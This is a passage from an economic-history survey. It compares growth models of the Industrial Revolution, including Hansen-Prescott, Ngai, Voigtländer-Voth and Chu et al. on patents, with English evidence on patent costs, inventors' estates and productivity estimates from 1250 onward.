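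None of the explanations suggests that births will start rising with income again. Hannusch and Yum (2026) survey the research and list several mechanisms that keep fertility low in rich countries, including demanding parenting standards, labour-market rules and later births. Most involve customs and institutions, which could change, but they would have to change a great deal for population to grow in proportion to output. The old feedback could return only if another input that can be accumulated, such as AI labour, took the place of people.

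## Models in which barriers set the date of industrialization

In the models of Kremer, Jones, and Galor and Weil, a growing population speeds up technology until income takes off. Hansen and Prescott (1998) removed this link in *Malthus to Solow* by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the size of the population. They then asked when people would start using a technology that needs no land. The take-off is inevitable both in this version of their model and in the published one (Hansen and Prescott 2002).

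### A technology that needs no land

Family farms and factories in the model produce the same good:

farm output = M × K^0.1 × L^0.6 × X^0.3

factory output = S × K^0.4 × L^0.6

K is capital, L is the number of workers and X is land. M and S measure the productivity of the two technologies. The fixed-factor share is 30% on farms and zero in factories.

Hansen and Prescott let M grow by 3.2% per 35-year generation, or 0.09% a year, which produces the population growth of about 0.3% a year that they found before 1800. They let S grow by 51.8% per generation, or 1.2% a year. Once nearly everyone works in factories, income per person doubles every 35 years, as it did in industrial countries after the Second World War.

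As long as S is low, only farms operate and the economy is Malthusian. Population growth absorbs every gain in M, so the wage w and the cost c of renting a unit of capital stay constant. Factories become profitable once

S > (c/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6

The right-hand side is the cost of making one unit of output in a factory where S equals 1. If c is 0.8 and w is 1.2, the threshold is 2, so a factory loses money at S = 1.9 and makes a profit at S = 2.1. The threshold is constant because w and c are constant, so S eventually passes it at any steady rate of growth. At 1.2% a year, S doubles in 58 years and rises tenfold in 193 years.

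After the switch, workers and capital move into factories, and within three generations farms use less than 1% of either. Additional people no longer crowd the land, so income rises even while population grows. Hansen and Prescott chose the response of population growth to income to match historical data, so the model does not explain why births fall.

In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, the value of land falls relative to output, as it did in the United States, where farmland was worth 88% of yearly output in 1870 and 9% in 1990. This is a partial check on the model, because they did not use land prices to choose its parameters.

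### Barriers that make capital expensive

The take-off is certain only if people are free to adopt the better technology. Hansen and Prescott noted that policy could hold S down and thereby determine when, "if ever", an industrial revolution occurs. They suggested that institutions might explain why England industrialized before China, even though China may have had more useful knowledge.

*Barriers and the Transition to Modern Growth* (Ngai 2003) adds such institutions to the model, partly because the original model makes a prediction that contradicts the historical record. In the original model, high wages make factories more expensive to run, so countries with high incomes before 1800 should have industrialized later, but they generally industrialized first. Population size affects the date of industrialization only through wages. By Ngai's formula, a country with twice as many people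 on the same land has wages about 21% lower and industrializes about 12 years sooner.

Ngai's barriers are taxes, corruption and other institutional factors that raise the price of capital goods. If the barrier is b, a person who gives up one unit of consumption gets only 1/b units of factory capital. This raises the threshold for S by a factor of b^0.4, which delays the switch by about 33.5 × ln(b) years. The table applies her formulas to two countries that are identical except that one has a barrier.

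| Barrier b | Delay of the switch (years) | Long-run income gap (ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 70 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 93 | 6.3 |
| 390 | 200 | 53 |

Ngai took 4 as her main value because machinery in the most expensive country cost about four times the American price between 1960 and 1985. With this barrier, the income gap widens to 3.2 while the country without the barrier grows faster, then narrows to 2.5 as the late starter catches up. Much of the gap between rich and poor countries today could therefore be temporary. The last row, which is not Ngai's, shows that a delay of two centuries would require an implausibly large barrier.

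A constant barrier can only postpone the switch. To prevent it forever, the barrier b would have to grow by about 3% a year, for example because guilds resisted each new machine as it appeared. Similarly, in Jones's model, if the scale effect is strong enough, the share of output paid to inventors affects when modern growth begins, but not whether it does.

Ngai applied the model to seven groups of countries, dating the start of modern growth in each and calculating the barriers that would explain the differences in dates. She put the start at 1820 for the earliest group, 1925 for Africa and 1960 for Asia without Japan. With a capital share of 0.5, these dates require a barrier of 9.5 for Africa and 13.5 for Asia. Both are well above 4, although some other measures of capital prices show larger differences between countries. Because she chose the barriers to fit the dates, the test of the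 theory is how well it explains the income gaps that followed, and it explains about 80% of them for most groups.

Japan and Argentina provide better evidence because price data show how their barriers changed. Ngai lowered Japan's barrier from 4 to 2 in 1890, after the reforms of the Meiji government, and to 0.7 in 1960, after the postwar reforms. She raised Argentina's from 1.5 to 2.1 in 1925. In the model, Japan then catches up rapidly, though more slowly than it actually did, and Argentina declines relative to Britain, as it did. For 1960 to 1995, however, the model predicts too much growth in Argentina. Other things also changed in both countries, so the fit doesn't show that capital prices alone caused the changes in growth.

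### How a delay can last two centuries

Parente and Prescott (2004), in *A Unified Theory of the Evolution of International Income Levels*, added a different kind of barrier to the two-technology model. They argued that all countries have access to the same knowledge, but that some societies make modern production less efficient by restricting which technologies and working practices firms may use. They concluded that plausible differences in efficiency, but not in savings rates, delay industrialization by more than two centuries.

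Their delays are longer than Ngai's partly because they assume a different path for modern technology. It improves at the slow traditional rate until 1700, and its growth rate then rises in a straight line to about 0.6% a year in 1825 and 1.2% in 1925. They base this on the historical record, which shows modest progress in the eighteenth century and much faster progress later in areas such as lighting, communication and transport.

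This assumption matters because the length of the delay depends as much on how fast the leading technology was improving as on the barrier itself. On their schedule, modern technology becomes about 2.9 times as productive between 1700 and 1900, so a country that used it 35% as efficiently as the leader would switch 200 years later. If technology had grown at 1.2% a year throughout, the same inefficiency would have delayed the switch by only 88 years. Similarly, Ngai's barrier of 4 would delay the switch by about 145 years instead of 46.

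A country can also industrialize late for reasons other than barriers to modern production. Gollin, Parente and Rogerson argue in *The Food Problem and the Evolution of International Income Levels* that most poor countries have to use much of their land and labour to feed themselves, which can delay industrial development.

### Industrialization as a matter of probability

The need for food is also central to *Why England?* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2006), which treats industrialization as the outcome of a random process. Households in the model buy a minimum amount of food first and spend part of any remaining income on manufactured goods. Higher incomes therefore raise demand for manufactures, which take more capital to produce than food. As the economy accumulates capital, it can use a wider range of specialized machines, which makes production more efficient and raises incomes further.

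Harvests vary randomly with the weather, so a series of good years can speed up this process and bad years can slow it down. High initial income makes industrialization more likely, the opposite of what Hansen and Prescott's model implies. In their model wages are only a cost to factories, whereas here they also create demand for factory goods.

Voigtländer and Voth matched the model to England in 1700, when manufacturing employed about 23% of all farming and manufacturing workers, and simulated the next 150 years 1,000 times. They report a range of outcomes rather than a single probability that England would industrialize. In the median simulation, manufacturing's share of these workers was 49% in 1850. England's actual performance was in the better half of the simulated outcomes, so luck may have helped.

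They then ran the model for other countries. France had a less than 25% chance of moving workers into manufacturing faster than Britain, and its manufacturing share in 1850 averaged 36.5% across simulations. Even the best simulation for China did worse than every simulation for England.

To find the source of England's advantage, they changed one English condition at a time.

| Simulation for England | Growth of income per person (% a year) | Population growth (% a year) | Workers in manufacturing, 1850 |
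|---|---|---|---|
| English conditions | 0.34 | 0.57 | 49.1% |
| Chinese birth rate | −0.15 | 0.12 | 4.6% |
| Chinese starting income | 0.13 | −0.08 | 28.2% |
| No support for the poor | 0.33 | 0.56 | 48.4% |

Demography matters most in these results. In north-western Europe, people married later in bad times and more women never married, so births fell when incomes did, which kept incomes above subsistence. Voigtländer and Voth instead gave China a constant birth rate in their model, so only starvation could limit its population.

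The size of the effect depends heavily on the Chinese birth rate they chose, 4% a year net of normal deaths. They took it from the highest fertility observed just before China's modern decline in births, long after 1700. In their simulations without harvest shocks, an economy with England's starting income could cope with population growth of up to 3.7% a year, and one with China's only 0.6%. The chosen rate is only just above England's limit, so a slightly lower one might have allowed England to industrialize anyway.

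Support for the poor made almost no difference. At its peak, England's Old Poor Law transferred 2.5% of national output to more than 11% of the population. In the model, relief keeps hungry people fit for work after a bad harvest, but English incomes in 1700 were already high enough that this rarely mattered.

### What counts as an institution

| Model | Institution | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ngai | Policies that raise the price of capital | A fourfold price delays the switch by 46 years |
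| Parente and Prescott | Restrictions on technology and working practices | Delays of more than two centuries |
| Voigtländer and Voth | Support for the poor | Almost none |

In Jones's model, institutions affect how many inventions the world makes. Ngai, and Parente and Prescott, take these inventions as given and ask whether institutions let people use them. Removing a barrier can therefore work faster than paying inventors better. A country that removes one can immediately start using technology that others developed over generations, as Japan did, while better-paid inventors still need time to find new ideas.

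Voigtländer and Voth's results are harder to divide between population and institutions, because England's marriage customs were social rules that affected births. Parente and Prescott also treat control over family size as an institution. They suggest that societies before 1700 limited their populations to keep living standards as high as they could without becoming too weak to defend their land. The largest effect in Voigtländer and Voth's simulations comes from an institution under this broader definition, but from demography if institutions include only laws about property, invention or relief.

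### Does a fixed rate of progress leave the main question open?

The main objection to Hansen and Prescott's approach is that it assumes the technical progress that an account of the Industrial Revolution should explain. The date of the take-off is also partly assumed. Parente and Prescott set the starting level of modern technology at 0.53, against 1 for traditional technology, so that their leading country would switch to modern technology in 1700.

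Modern technology is also unlikely to have always improved by 1.2% a year, because it would then have been about 150,000 times less productive a thousand years before the switch. Progress must therefore have sped up at some point, as Parente and Prescott assume it did after 1700. In Kremer's model, population causes this speed-up, and Jones adds better pay for inventors as a second cause. Hansen and Prescott's model explains why existing inventions began to raise incomes instead of population, but it doesn't explain the speed-up.

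The objection is weaker when the question is why some countries industrialized before others. If every country could use the same inventions, barriers can explain why Japan started decades after Britain, while the cause of the inventions cannot. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts also preferred models with a fixed rate of progress, because models that explained progress did not seem to fit the contrast between England and France.

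Voigtländer and Voth tried to explain most productivity growth within the model without giving larger countries an advantage. Using data for only four periods, they estimated that manufacturing productivity rises 0.44% for every 1% increase in capital. They acknowledge that faster productivity growth could have caused the investment, rather than the other way around.

Population growth still contributes to productivity growth in the model, even though population size does not. If population and capital both grow by 0.57% a year, manufacturing productivity rises by about 0.25% a year. This resembles a semi-endogenous growth model, with capital in place of researchers.

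Hansen and Prescott's mechanism does not require a fixed rate of progress. If a larger population had produced more inventions, S would still have passed the threshold, but the date would have depended on population. The switch to factories would then have strengthened Kremer's feedback by lowering the fixed-factor share. As long as births kept rising with income, growth would have been more likely to explode after the switch than before it.

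## Patents and what inventors earned in industrializing England

Jones inferred the share of output paid to inventors from population figures, without any data on what they earned. Some evidence on their earnings exists for England, which industrialized first, had granted patents since the reign of Elizabeth I, and kept records of what people left when they died.

An English patent gave an inventor the sole right to an invention for 14 years. Its purpose was to raise appropriability, the part of an invention's value that the inventor can keep. Inventors could also keep their methods secret, rely on a head start over rivals, or seek a reward from the state.

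### When a market is large enough for invention

A larger population matters in Kremer's model because it contains more inventors, and in Peretto's *From Smith to Schumpeter* (2015) because it contains more customers. In Peretto's theory, firms start to innovate once the market is large enough, and income per person then follows an S-shaped path. Chu, Kou and Wang (2019) added patents to this theory in *Effects of Patents on the Transition from Stagnation to Growth*.

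Each firm in their model makes one product at a cost of 1 per unit and sells it at a price μ. Patents determine μ because they make copying more expensive. If rivals can copy the product at a cost of 1.4 per unit, the firm can charge up to 1.4 without losing its customers. Adjusted for quality, the firm's yearly sales are:

q = (s/μ)^(1/(1−s)) × L / N^κ

L is population and N is the number of products. The share of output spent on these products is s, and κ, between 0 and 1, measures how far each additional product takes customers from the others. A higher price reduces sales, and a larger population increases them.

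A new firm pays an entry cost of V × q and then a fixed running cost of F each year. Suppose savers want a return of 3% a year and population grows by 0.5%. The firm's value then grows by 0.5% a year without any effort, so its profits need to yield only the remaining 2.5% on the entry cost. Calling this difference d, a new firm enters if:

(μ − 1) × q − F > d × V × q

This is the same as q > F / (μ − 1 − dV). Until sales exceed that level, nobody develops new products and income per person stays constant. Sales rise only because population grows, so population growth determines when invention begins.

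### Why stronger patents help at first and hurt later

Combining the two formulas shows how many people the economy needs before invention starts:

threshold population is proportional to μ^(1/(1−s)) / (μ − 1 − dV)

A higher price raises the numerator, because each customer buys less, and the denominator, because each sale earns more. The second effect is larger as long as the price is below 1/s, the price a monopolist who did not fear copying would charge. Stronger patents therefore lower the threshold and make the take-off happen earlier.

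Later, firms also spend money improving their existing products. The gain from better quality is proportional to the profit a product already earns, so research is most profitable for products with large sales. But stronger patents let a firm break even on fewer sales, so more firms enter and divide the market. In the long run, each product's sales fall by more than its margin rises, so research becomes less profitable.

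Chu and colleagues did not calibrate the model. The table uses illustrative values: s and κ of 1/2, an entry cost V of 4, a running cost F of 0.33, and the rates of 3% and 0.5% given above. A 1% improvement in the quality of a firm's own product raises its sales by 0.25%.

| | Price 40% above cost | Price 45% above cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold population (index) | 100 | 92 |
| Start of invention | | 17 years earlier |
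| Long-run sales per product | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| Long-run yearly profit per product, before research | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Long-run return on research | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Long-run growth of income per person | 2.0% | 0.9% |

With these numbers, slightly stronger patents bring the take-off forward by less than a generation and then cut growth by more than half. Other values would change the size of these effects, but not their direction under the conditions that Chu and colleagues impose.

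This differs from Jones's model, in which paying inventors more always speeds up the discovery of ideas. In the table, the markup over cost is 14.3% of output at the lower price and 15.5% at the higher one, yet the higher-price economy eventually grows more slowly. Growth therefore depends on how inventors are paid as well as how much. Prizes for improving existing products, for example, would not divide the market as new patented products do.

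In this model, population size affects when the take-off happens but not long-run growth, because a larger population supports more products rather than larger sales of each one. Growth can continue even with a constant population, as in Galor and Weil's model. The threshold also depends on sales, so things other than population can help an economy reach it. Chu, Peretto and Wang (2020), in *Agricultural Revolution and Industrialization*, found that better farming enlarges industrial firms by freeing workers from producing food.

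### Can the theory explain England's take-off?

Chu and colleagues quote the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas, who thought that property rights and patent law had created the conditions for the Industrial Revolution by 1700. Sceptics such as Joel Mokyr reply that England had patents long before it industrialized and that many inventors did without them.

Chu and colleagues answer that in their model stronger patents make a take-off earlier but not immediate. This is correct, but the model allows only a short wait. It applies only while existing firms make a profit, so sales must already be above F / (μ − 1) at the start. With the illustrative values and a price 40% above cost, population needs at most 58 years to grow from that level to the take-off threshold, but almost 150 years passed between 1624, when Parliament confirmed the Crown's right to grant patents for inventions,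 and the usual date for the start of the Industrial Revolution. The model also has no land, so a growing population never makes people poorer, and it cannot explain the Malthusian centuries before the take-off.

Chu and colleagues argue that if patented invention became more profitable, inventors would move into it from unpatented work until the two paid equally again. Better patents would then raise the pay of inventors who never used them. The effect could still be small if patents covered only a small part of all invention, or if inventors did not choose their work based on profit.

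They also point out that Britain had a patent system before the United States did, industrialized first and later grew more slowly, as their model predicts. But the two countries differed in so many other ways that this comparison provides little evidence for the effect of patents. Evidence on how English patents worked is more informative.

### The cost of an English patent

Before 1852 an inventor had to take a patent petition through ten stages, according to Bottomley's *Patenting in England, Scotland and Ireland during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852*. The petition went to a Secretary of State, then to one of the government's law officers for a report, and then to the monarch for a signature. Clerks in four more offices prepared further documents before the Lord Chancellor sealed the patent. Finally, the inventor had to submit a specification, which was a detailed description of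 the invention.

Only the law officer's report involved any real scrutiny. The other stages survived from an act of 1535, which created them so that unsalaried officials could live on the fees. Inventors had to carry the papers from one office to the next, and one man in the early eighteenth century spent five months in London doing so. From the 1770s, agents did this work for ten guineas (£10.50) per patent, and by 1829 an inventor could complete the remaining steps by post. The process took as long as six months in the eighteenth century, about two months in 1829 and one month in 1849.

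Office fees for an English patent barely changed, from nearly £98 in 1808 to nearly £100 in 1849. Bottomley puts the minimum cost of an enforceable English patent at around £145, or about four years' pay for an average worker. This includes the office fees, an agent, the fees for the specification and technical help with writing it. Scotland and Ireland required separate patents, bringing the total to £380, which he equates to about £270,000 in 2013, scaled by average earnings.

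At an interest rate of 5%, an inventor needed an extra £15 a year for 14 years to recover £145. A wealthy manufacturer could expect that from a modest improvement, but a weaver might not have been able to raise the £145 even for a device worth far more. *What explains patenting behaviour during Britain's Industrial Revolution?*, a study of patentees' occupations, found that skilled inventors used the system intensively and often patented more valuable inventions.

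Parliament replaced the three systems with a single British patent in 1852. It cost £25 at first, another £50 after three years and another £100 after seven, so an inventor could test an idea before paying most of the price. England had granted 455 patents in 1851, and the new office granted 2,187 in 1853. Some inventors had probably waited for the reform, and the two figures cover slightly different areas. Even so, the near fivefold increase suggests that most inventions worth patenting at the new price had gone unpatented because of the old fees.

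The reform therefore made patent protection much cheaper, but it came about 80 years after the Industrial Revolution began. If patents contributed to the early cotton mills, steam engines and ironworks, they did so under the older, expensive system.

### Enforcing a patent

A patent was worth having only if its owner could defend it. After 1688 the courts replaced ministers as the main judges of whether a patent was valid, and they could be strict. In *Templeton v MacFarlane* (1848), a Scottish court found that one part of a patented invention was not new. Scots law might have let the rest of the patent stand, but the judges, one of whom said he regretted it, followed the English rule that a patent claiming too much was entirely void. This rule explains why inventors paid for expert help with their specifications. That help cost £20 on average and up to £200 in one agent's experience.

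Bottomley counts 389 reported patent cases in England before 1852, compared with 22 in Scotland and 3 in Ireland. English officials had issued more than 10,500 patents by March 1845, so there was at most one reported case for every 27 patents. A case cost the two sides about £600 in total, so each spent roughly twice the price of the patent. Bottomley reasons that people went to court only over valuable patents, so the number of cases indicates how important patents were in each country. The low number of cases per patent could mean that copying was rare or that most owners could not afford to stop it.

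He also argues that judges extended and clarified patent law from the second half of the eighteenth century, whereas earlier historians thought the system worked badly. James Watt is the best-known inventor to benefit. He patented the separate condenser, which made steam engines more efficient, and enforced his rights rigorously against other engineers. He made a fortune, although the chemist Claude Berthollet had advised him that a lover of science had little need of one.

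### Did inventors respond to profit?

In Jones's model, people become inventors when invention pays as well as other work. Mokyr has argued that curiosity, ambition and altruism may have mattered more when most inventors worked for themselves. If so, giving inventors a larger share of output would not have produced many more inventions.

Bottomley tested this with Scottish and Irish patents. About 96% of them extended protection that the inventor also had in England, and more than four fifths of the patentees lived in England. The number of these patents therefore reflects how many inventors thought a second market was worth the cost, and is a poor measure of how inventive Scots or Irish people were. Bottomley found that inventors' choices closely followed the market opportunities for their inventions. The number of Scottish patents rose steeply in the 1830s, as Scottish manufacturing industrialized.

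This is good evidence that people who already had an English patent responded to profit. It does not show why they invented, since someone may invent out of curiosity and then sell the result as profitably as possible. The test also leaves out inventors who never patented. Petra Moser's study of the exhibits at the Great Exhibition of 1851, which Bottomley cites, found that a substantial share had no patent and that patenting varied widely between industries. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, found that over 40% of 759 mechanics and engineers never patented. Many relied on secrecy or on being first to the market.

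Patent counts are a poor measure of invention. The number of English patents began to grow faster in the late 1750s, and the economic historian Richard Sullivan took this as the start of the Industrial Revolution. Christine MacLeod attributes the increase partly to growing sales of machinery and consumer goods, which made protection more valuable. She also thinks inventors increasingly patented improvements to stop competitors from patenting them first. Such defensive patents increase the count and inventors' costs without any additional invention.

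### What the textile inventors kept

Textiles were the most important industry of the period, but their inventors profited little from patents. Clark (2002), in *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution*, attributes about 48% of British productivity growth between 1780 and 1860 to cotton, worsted and woollen cloth. Of the early cotton inventors he discusses, only Richard Arkwright profited from a patent.

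John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which sped up weaving, but the cost of defending the patent in court ruined him. James Hargreaves and Samuel Crompton, who built new spinning machines, and Edmund Cartwright, who built a power loom, gained nothing from patent protection. The government later gave Crompton and Cartwright modest pensions. Even Arkwright lost his patents in 1785 and made most of his money from his factories, so it is hard to tell how much of his fortune came from the patents.

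These textile machines were easy to copy. A rival needed only to see one, or to pay someone who worked with it. Arkwright complained that his workers would give away his methods for a penny more in wages, and Richard Roberts, another textile inventor, thought a quart of ale was enough. A copy of a large steam engine was harder to hide and easier to identify in court, which may be one reason Watt did better. Meisenzahl and Mokyr do not regard textiles as typical, so inventors in engineering may not have earned such poor returns.

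Slow adoption also reduced the rewards. Inventors made many of the famous machines between 1760 and 1801, but by Clark's estimates productivity grew by only 0.24% a year in that period, the same rate as in the previous sixty years. Over four fifths of the productivity gain between 1760 and 1861 came after 1801. By then patents from before 1787 had normally expired, so the inventors of the early machines could no longer charge for their use.

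### Grants and prizes

France relied more on direct rewards. Its kings could give an inventor exclusive rights, a lump sum, a pension, a noble title that brought exemption from taxes, or help setting up a factory. After his legal defeats and Parliament's refusal to give him money, Kay went to France in 1749 and received large cash grants for teaching weavers to use his shuttle. The Swiss inventor Aimé Argand patented an oil lamp in England in 1784, but so many people copied it that he had to sue, and a court declared the patent invalid in 1785. In France he received £1,000 to build a factory.

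A grant lets everyone use an invention immediately, without the high price that a patent sustains for 14 years. Grants also suit inventions that are easy to copy. But officials have to judge which inventions deserve money, and Clark notes that inventors with political connections could obtain monopolies they had not earned.

Jones counts patronage and prizes as part of the innovation share, so in principle a French inventor could have been as well paid as an English one. Yet France industrialized later, and in 1860 its industrial output per person was 31% of Britain's. Either French rewards were smaller in total than these cases suggest, or the pay of inventors was not the main difference between the two countries. These examples are not enough to tell which, because nobody has added up what all inventors received in either country.

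### The estates that inventors left

If Kay's fate was typical, profit can hardly have driven the Industrial Revolution. To find out whether it was typical, Bottomley (2019), in *The returns to invention during the British industrial revolution*, collected probate records, which give the value of a dead person's estate. He started from Meisenzahl and Mokyr's list of inventors and compared the estates of 422 inventors who died between 1800 and 1870 with those of adult men in general.

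He then addressed the objection that inventors may have come from rich families. For 143 of the inventors, he found at least one brother who had reached 25 and died in Britain in the same period, for a total of 253 brothers. Brothers had similar inheritances and tended to enter similar occupations.

| Value of estate | All men who died in 1858 | Inventors' brothers | The 143 inventors with brothers | All 422 inventors |
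|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £200, or no will | 87.7% | 50.2% | 17.5% | 29.4% |
| £200–£1,000 | 6.7% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| £1,000–£10,000 | 4.6% | 27.3% | 24.5% | 24.6% |
| £10,000–£50,000 | 0.8% | 9.5% | 30.8% | 22.5% |
| £50,000 or more | 0.2% | 4.3% | 19.6% | 14.2% |

About 1% of men left £10,000 or more at death, compared with 14% of inventors' brothers and 50% of the inventors themselves. Family background therefore mattered a great deal but doesn't explain the whole advantage. Where the inventor left at least £50,000, 23 of the 52 brothers left less than £200 or no will.

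Bottomley concludes that the additional wealth came from invention. The comparison with brothers makes this plausible but leaves other explanations open. An inventor may have been more talented or ambitious than his brother and would have become richer in any trade. Historians are also more likely to list an inventor whose machines succeeded, so the sample probably contains too few failures. Finally, the records combine income from inventions with other business income, so Arkwright would count as a rich inventor although most of his money came from running factories.

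This last point is less of a problem for the question of incentives, because a manufacturer who used a new machine before his competitors earned more from the invention, whether or not anyone paid him a royalty. Jones defines the innovation share broadly enough to include such profits. Clark's evidence shows that patents in cotton were rarely profitable, while Bottomley's shows that being an inventor usually was, perhaps through a head start, a reputation or a well-run firm. The two findings are compatible, but together they support giving patents less credit than North and Thomas did.

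### How well Jones's innovation share fits

To check whether patents could have paid inventors as much as Jones inferred, suppose that inventors had patented every improvement in British productivity and charged users the full saving for 14 years. Their income in any year, as a share of output, would then have been about 14 times the yearly growth rate of productivity.

| Period | British productivity growth per year | Most that 14-year patents could have paid | Jones's innovation share | Part of the maximum needed |
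|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1801 | 0.24% | 3.4% | 0.88% (1700–1800) | 26% |
| 1801–1831 | 0.53% | 7.4% | 0.40% (1800–1900) | 5% |
| 1831–1861 | 1.10% | 15.4% | 0.40% (1800–1900) | 3% |

The nineteenth-century share looks easy to reach, even if most inventors had no patent and most patentees kept little of what their inventions were worth. The eighteenth-century share would have required inventors to keep about a quarter of the maximum, which is hard to reconcile with what happened to Kay, Hargreaves and Crompton. But Jones's figures cover the whole world, while the productivity figures cover only Britain. If Britain had produced a tenth of world output and inventors elsewhere had earned nothing, a world share of 0.40% would have meant 4% in Britain.

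The history of English patents fits the level of Jones's estimated inventors' share better than it fits the share's fall from the eighteenth century to the nineteenth. Patents became quicker to obtain, patent agents opened the system to inventors outside London, and the reform of 1852 cut the initial price of a patent by more than four fifths. Bottomley also sees the law improving from the later eighteenth century. None of this suggests that inventors kept less of the value they created. Jones's low simulated incomes had already raised the suspicion that his method understates the nineteenth-century share, and this evidence supports it.

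The table also shows that faster growth can raise inventors' pay. The maximum that patents could have paid rose more than fourfold between 1760–1801 and 1831–1861 because productivity was growing faster, although patents did not get longer. If inventors always kept the same fraction of the value of their work, their share of output would have risen by as much. Faster invention could therefore have caused part of the increase that Jones credits to institutions.

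Another difficulty is that Jones assumed inventors earned the same wages as other workers. The estates suggest that some inventors earned a lot and others little, since 14% left at least £50,000 and 29% left less than £200 or no will. If inventors earned ten times the average wage, a share of 0.40% would support only about 0.04% of workers as inventors. But the hope of a fortune like Arkwright's may have attracted people who ended up earning less than they would have in an ordinary trade. In that case, more people were looking for ideas than the payments imply.

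The inventors Bottomley studied had all died by 1870. English patents and estates can therefore show that invention was already a profitable occupation during industrialization, but they cannot confirm the rise in inventors' pay after 1900, on which Jones's result mostly depends.

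## What English records say about population and property rights

English records of wages, prices and population go back to the thirteenth century, much further than the evidence on inventors' earnings. Economists can use these records to test the timing of both explanations. If a larger population or more secure property rights started modern growth, the population or the law must have changed before growth began.

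### Reading productivity from wages and population

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity decade by decade from 1250 onwards. They relied mainly on population and the wages of unskilled building workers, which are among the best-measured series for so long a period. In their simplest model, land is fixed and employers pay workers what the last one hired adds to output:

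real wage = (1 − α) × A × (X / L)^α

Here A is productivity, X is land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α is the percentage by which wages fall when the number of workers rises by 1% and productivity stays the same. They estimated α at 0.70 by comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s, assuming that the Black Death caused most of the change in between. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 capped wages.

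Any change in wages that population does not explain then counts as a change in productivity. If the population doubled and productivity did not change, wages would fall by 38%, so if wages stayed the same, productivity must have risen by 62%.

Between 1300 and 1450 plagues halved the English population, and wages rose steeply. By 1600 the population had recovered and wages had fallen. In 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity had barely grown in more than three centuries. Later in the seventeenth century, wages rose above the level implied by the earlier relationship between population and wages.

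Productivity in this method is a residual, like Jones's innovation share, so it includes inventions but also trade, colonial profits, Henry VIII's sale of monastic land and any other change that made labour and land yield more.

### When growth began and how fast it was

Bouscasse and colleagues allowed the average growth rate to change once between 1550 and 1800 and again in 1810. They then added capital to the model and finally let the importance of land decline after 1760, as coal and steam replaced animals and firewood, which need land.

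| Model | Before 1600 | About 1600 to 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% (−1 to 2) | 4% (2 to 10) | 19% (17 to 22) |
| With capital | 0% (−1 to 1) | 3% (1 to 5) | 16% (11 to 20) |
| With capital and declining importance of land | 0% (−1 to 1) | 2% (1 to 4) | 5% (3 to 8) |

The table gives productivity growth per decade, with 95% intervals in brackets. In the last row, which they prefer, productivity grows only about 0.2% a year after 1600. Much of the nineteenth-century acceleration in the first two rows comes from the declining importance of land, which Hansen and Prescott describe as a switch to factories. Productivity still grows faster after 1810 in the last row, whereas Jones's inferred innovation share falls after 1800.

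The date of the first change is uncertain. In the simplest model, 1600 is the most likely decade, but the probability that growth began before 1640 is 59%, and the probability that it began before 1680 is 73%. The richer models favour 1600 more strongly.

The estimated growth rates changed between drafts. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) gave 4% a decade for 1600 to 1810. A later draft, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023), gave 3% a decade for 1600 to 1760 and 6% from 1770. All three versions date the start of growth to 1600.

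Clark's rival series implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it rose by 95% between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the gap between the two series to an error in an earlier version of Clark's, which produced a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550. Clark thought the swings in his series would be inexplicable if they were real. The newer estimates look more plausible, but they assume that employers paid workers their full contribution to output. If employers had gradually lost the power to underpay workers, the change would appear as productivity growth in these estimates.

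The growth that began around 1600 may not have come mainly from new inventions. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) tracks the number of English publications on practical techniques, which rose slowly after 1700 and much faster by the middle of the eighteenth century. Its main analysis leaves out publications before 1650, because there were few of them and the Civil War distorted the numbers. Craftsmen may also have improved their methods without writing about them. Still, growth began about a century before the increase in publications, so trade or better use of land could have caused its first phase.

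### Did a larger English population speed up progress?

England had about as many people in 1630 as in 1300, yet productivity was stagnant around 1300 and growing after 1600. In a one-country version of Kremer's model, where English technology depends on the number of people in England, productivity should have grown equally fast at both times, so something other than the size of the English population must have changed.

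Crafts and Mills (2009), in *From Malthus to Solow*, used time-series methods to test whether a growing English population led to faster technical progress, as unified growth models assume. They found no evidence that it did. They also found that real wages had no upward trend until the end of the eighteenth century.

Later work by Crafts and Mills gives a reason for caution about these results. Their 2009 article used Clark's series of daily wages, while *The Race Between Population and Technology* (2020) used yearly earnings, which also reflect how many days people worked. Earnings rose by 0.45% a year from 1660, whereas daily wages had stayed flat. Crafts and Mills also found that before 1760 deaths rose when earnings fell, which their 2009 results had not shown. The 2020 model leaves out any effect of population on technology, so it does not test whether the earlier finding holds with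 the better data.

A test on one country can reveal little about the scale effect if ideas cross borders. England had about 5.3 million people in 1660, roughly 1% of the world's population. Suppose ideas were shared worldwide and the number of new ideas was proportional to the number of people. Doubling the English population would then raise the flow of ideas by 1%, and growth of 2% a decade would become 2.02%. If England exchanged ideas only within a region of 50 million people, growth would rise to about 2.2%. Both changes are far too small to detect when growth estimated at 2% could be anywhere between 1% and 4%.

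The English evidence therefore rules out the idea that England's own population determined its technology, but not that the population of Europe or the world did. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that world population growth between 1200 and 1500 implies productivity growth of 0.4% a decade, which is too slow for their method to distinguish from zero. The same calculation for 1500 to 1800, when world population grew by about 0.2% a year, gives about 1.4% a decade. The same simple model estimates 4% a decade for England after 1600, with an interval entirely above 1.4%, so world population growth explains at most part of England's acceleration.

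Mokyr and Voth (2009), in *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870*, describe Kremer's transition as one long, gradual acceleration. A jump from zero to steady growth in 1600 could still fit this description, because a method that allows only two changes in the growth rate will turn a gradual acceleration into steps. In the simple model, growth per decade rises gradually, from 3.2% in 1600–1640 to 4.2% in 1640–1680 and 4.5% in 1680–1810.

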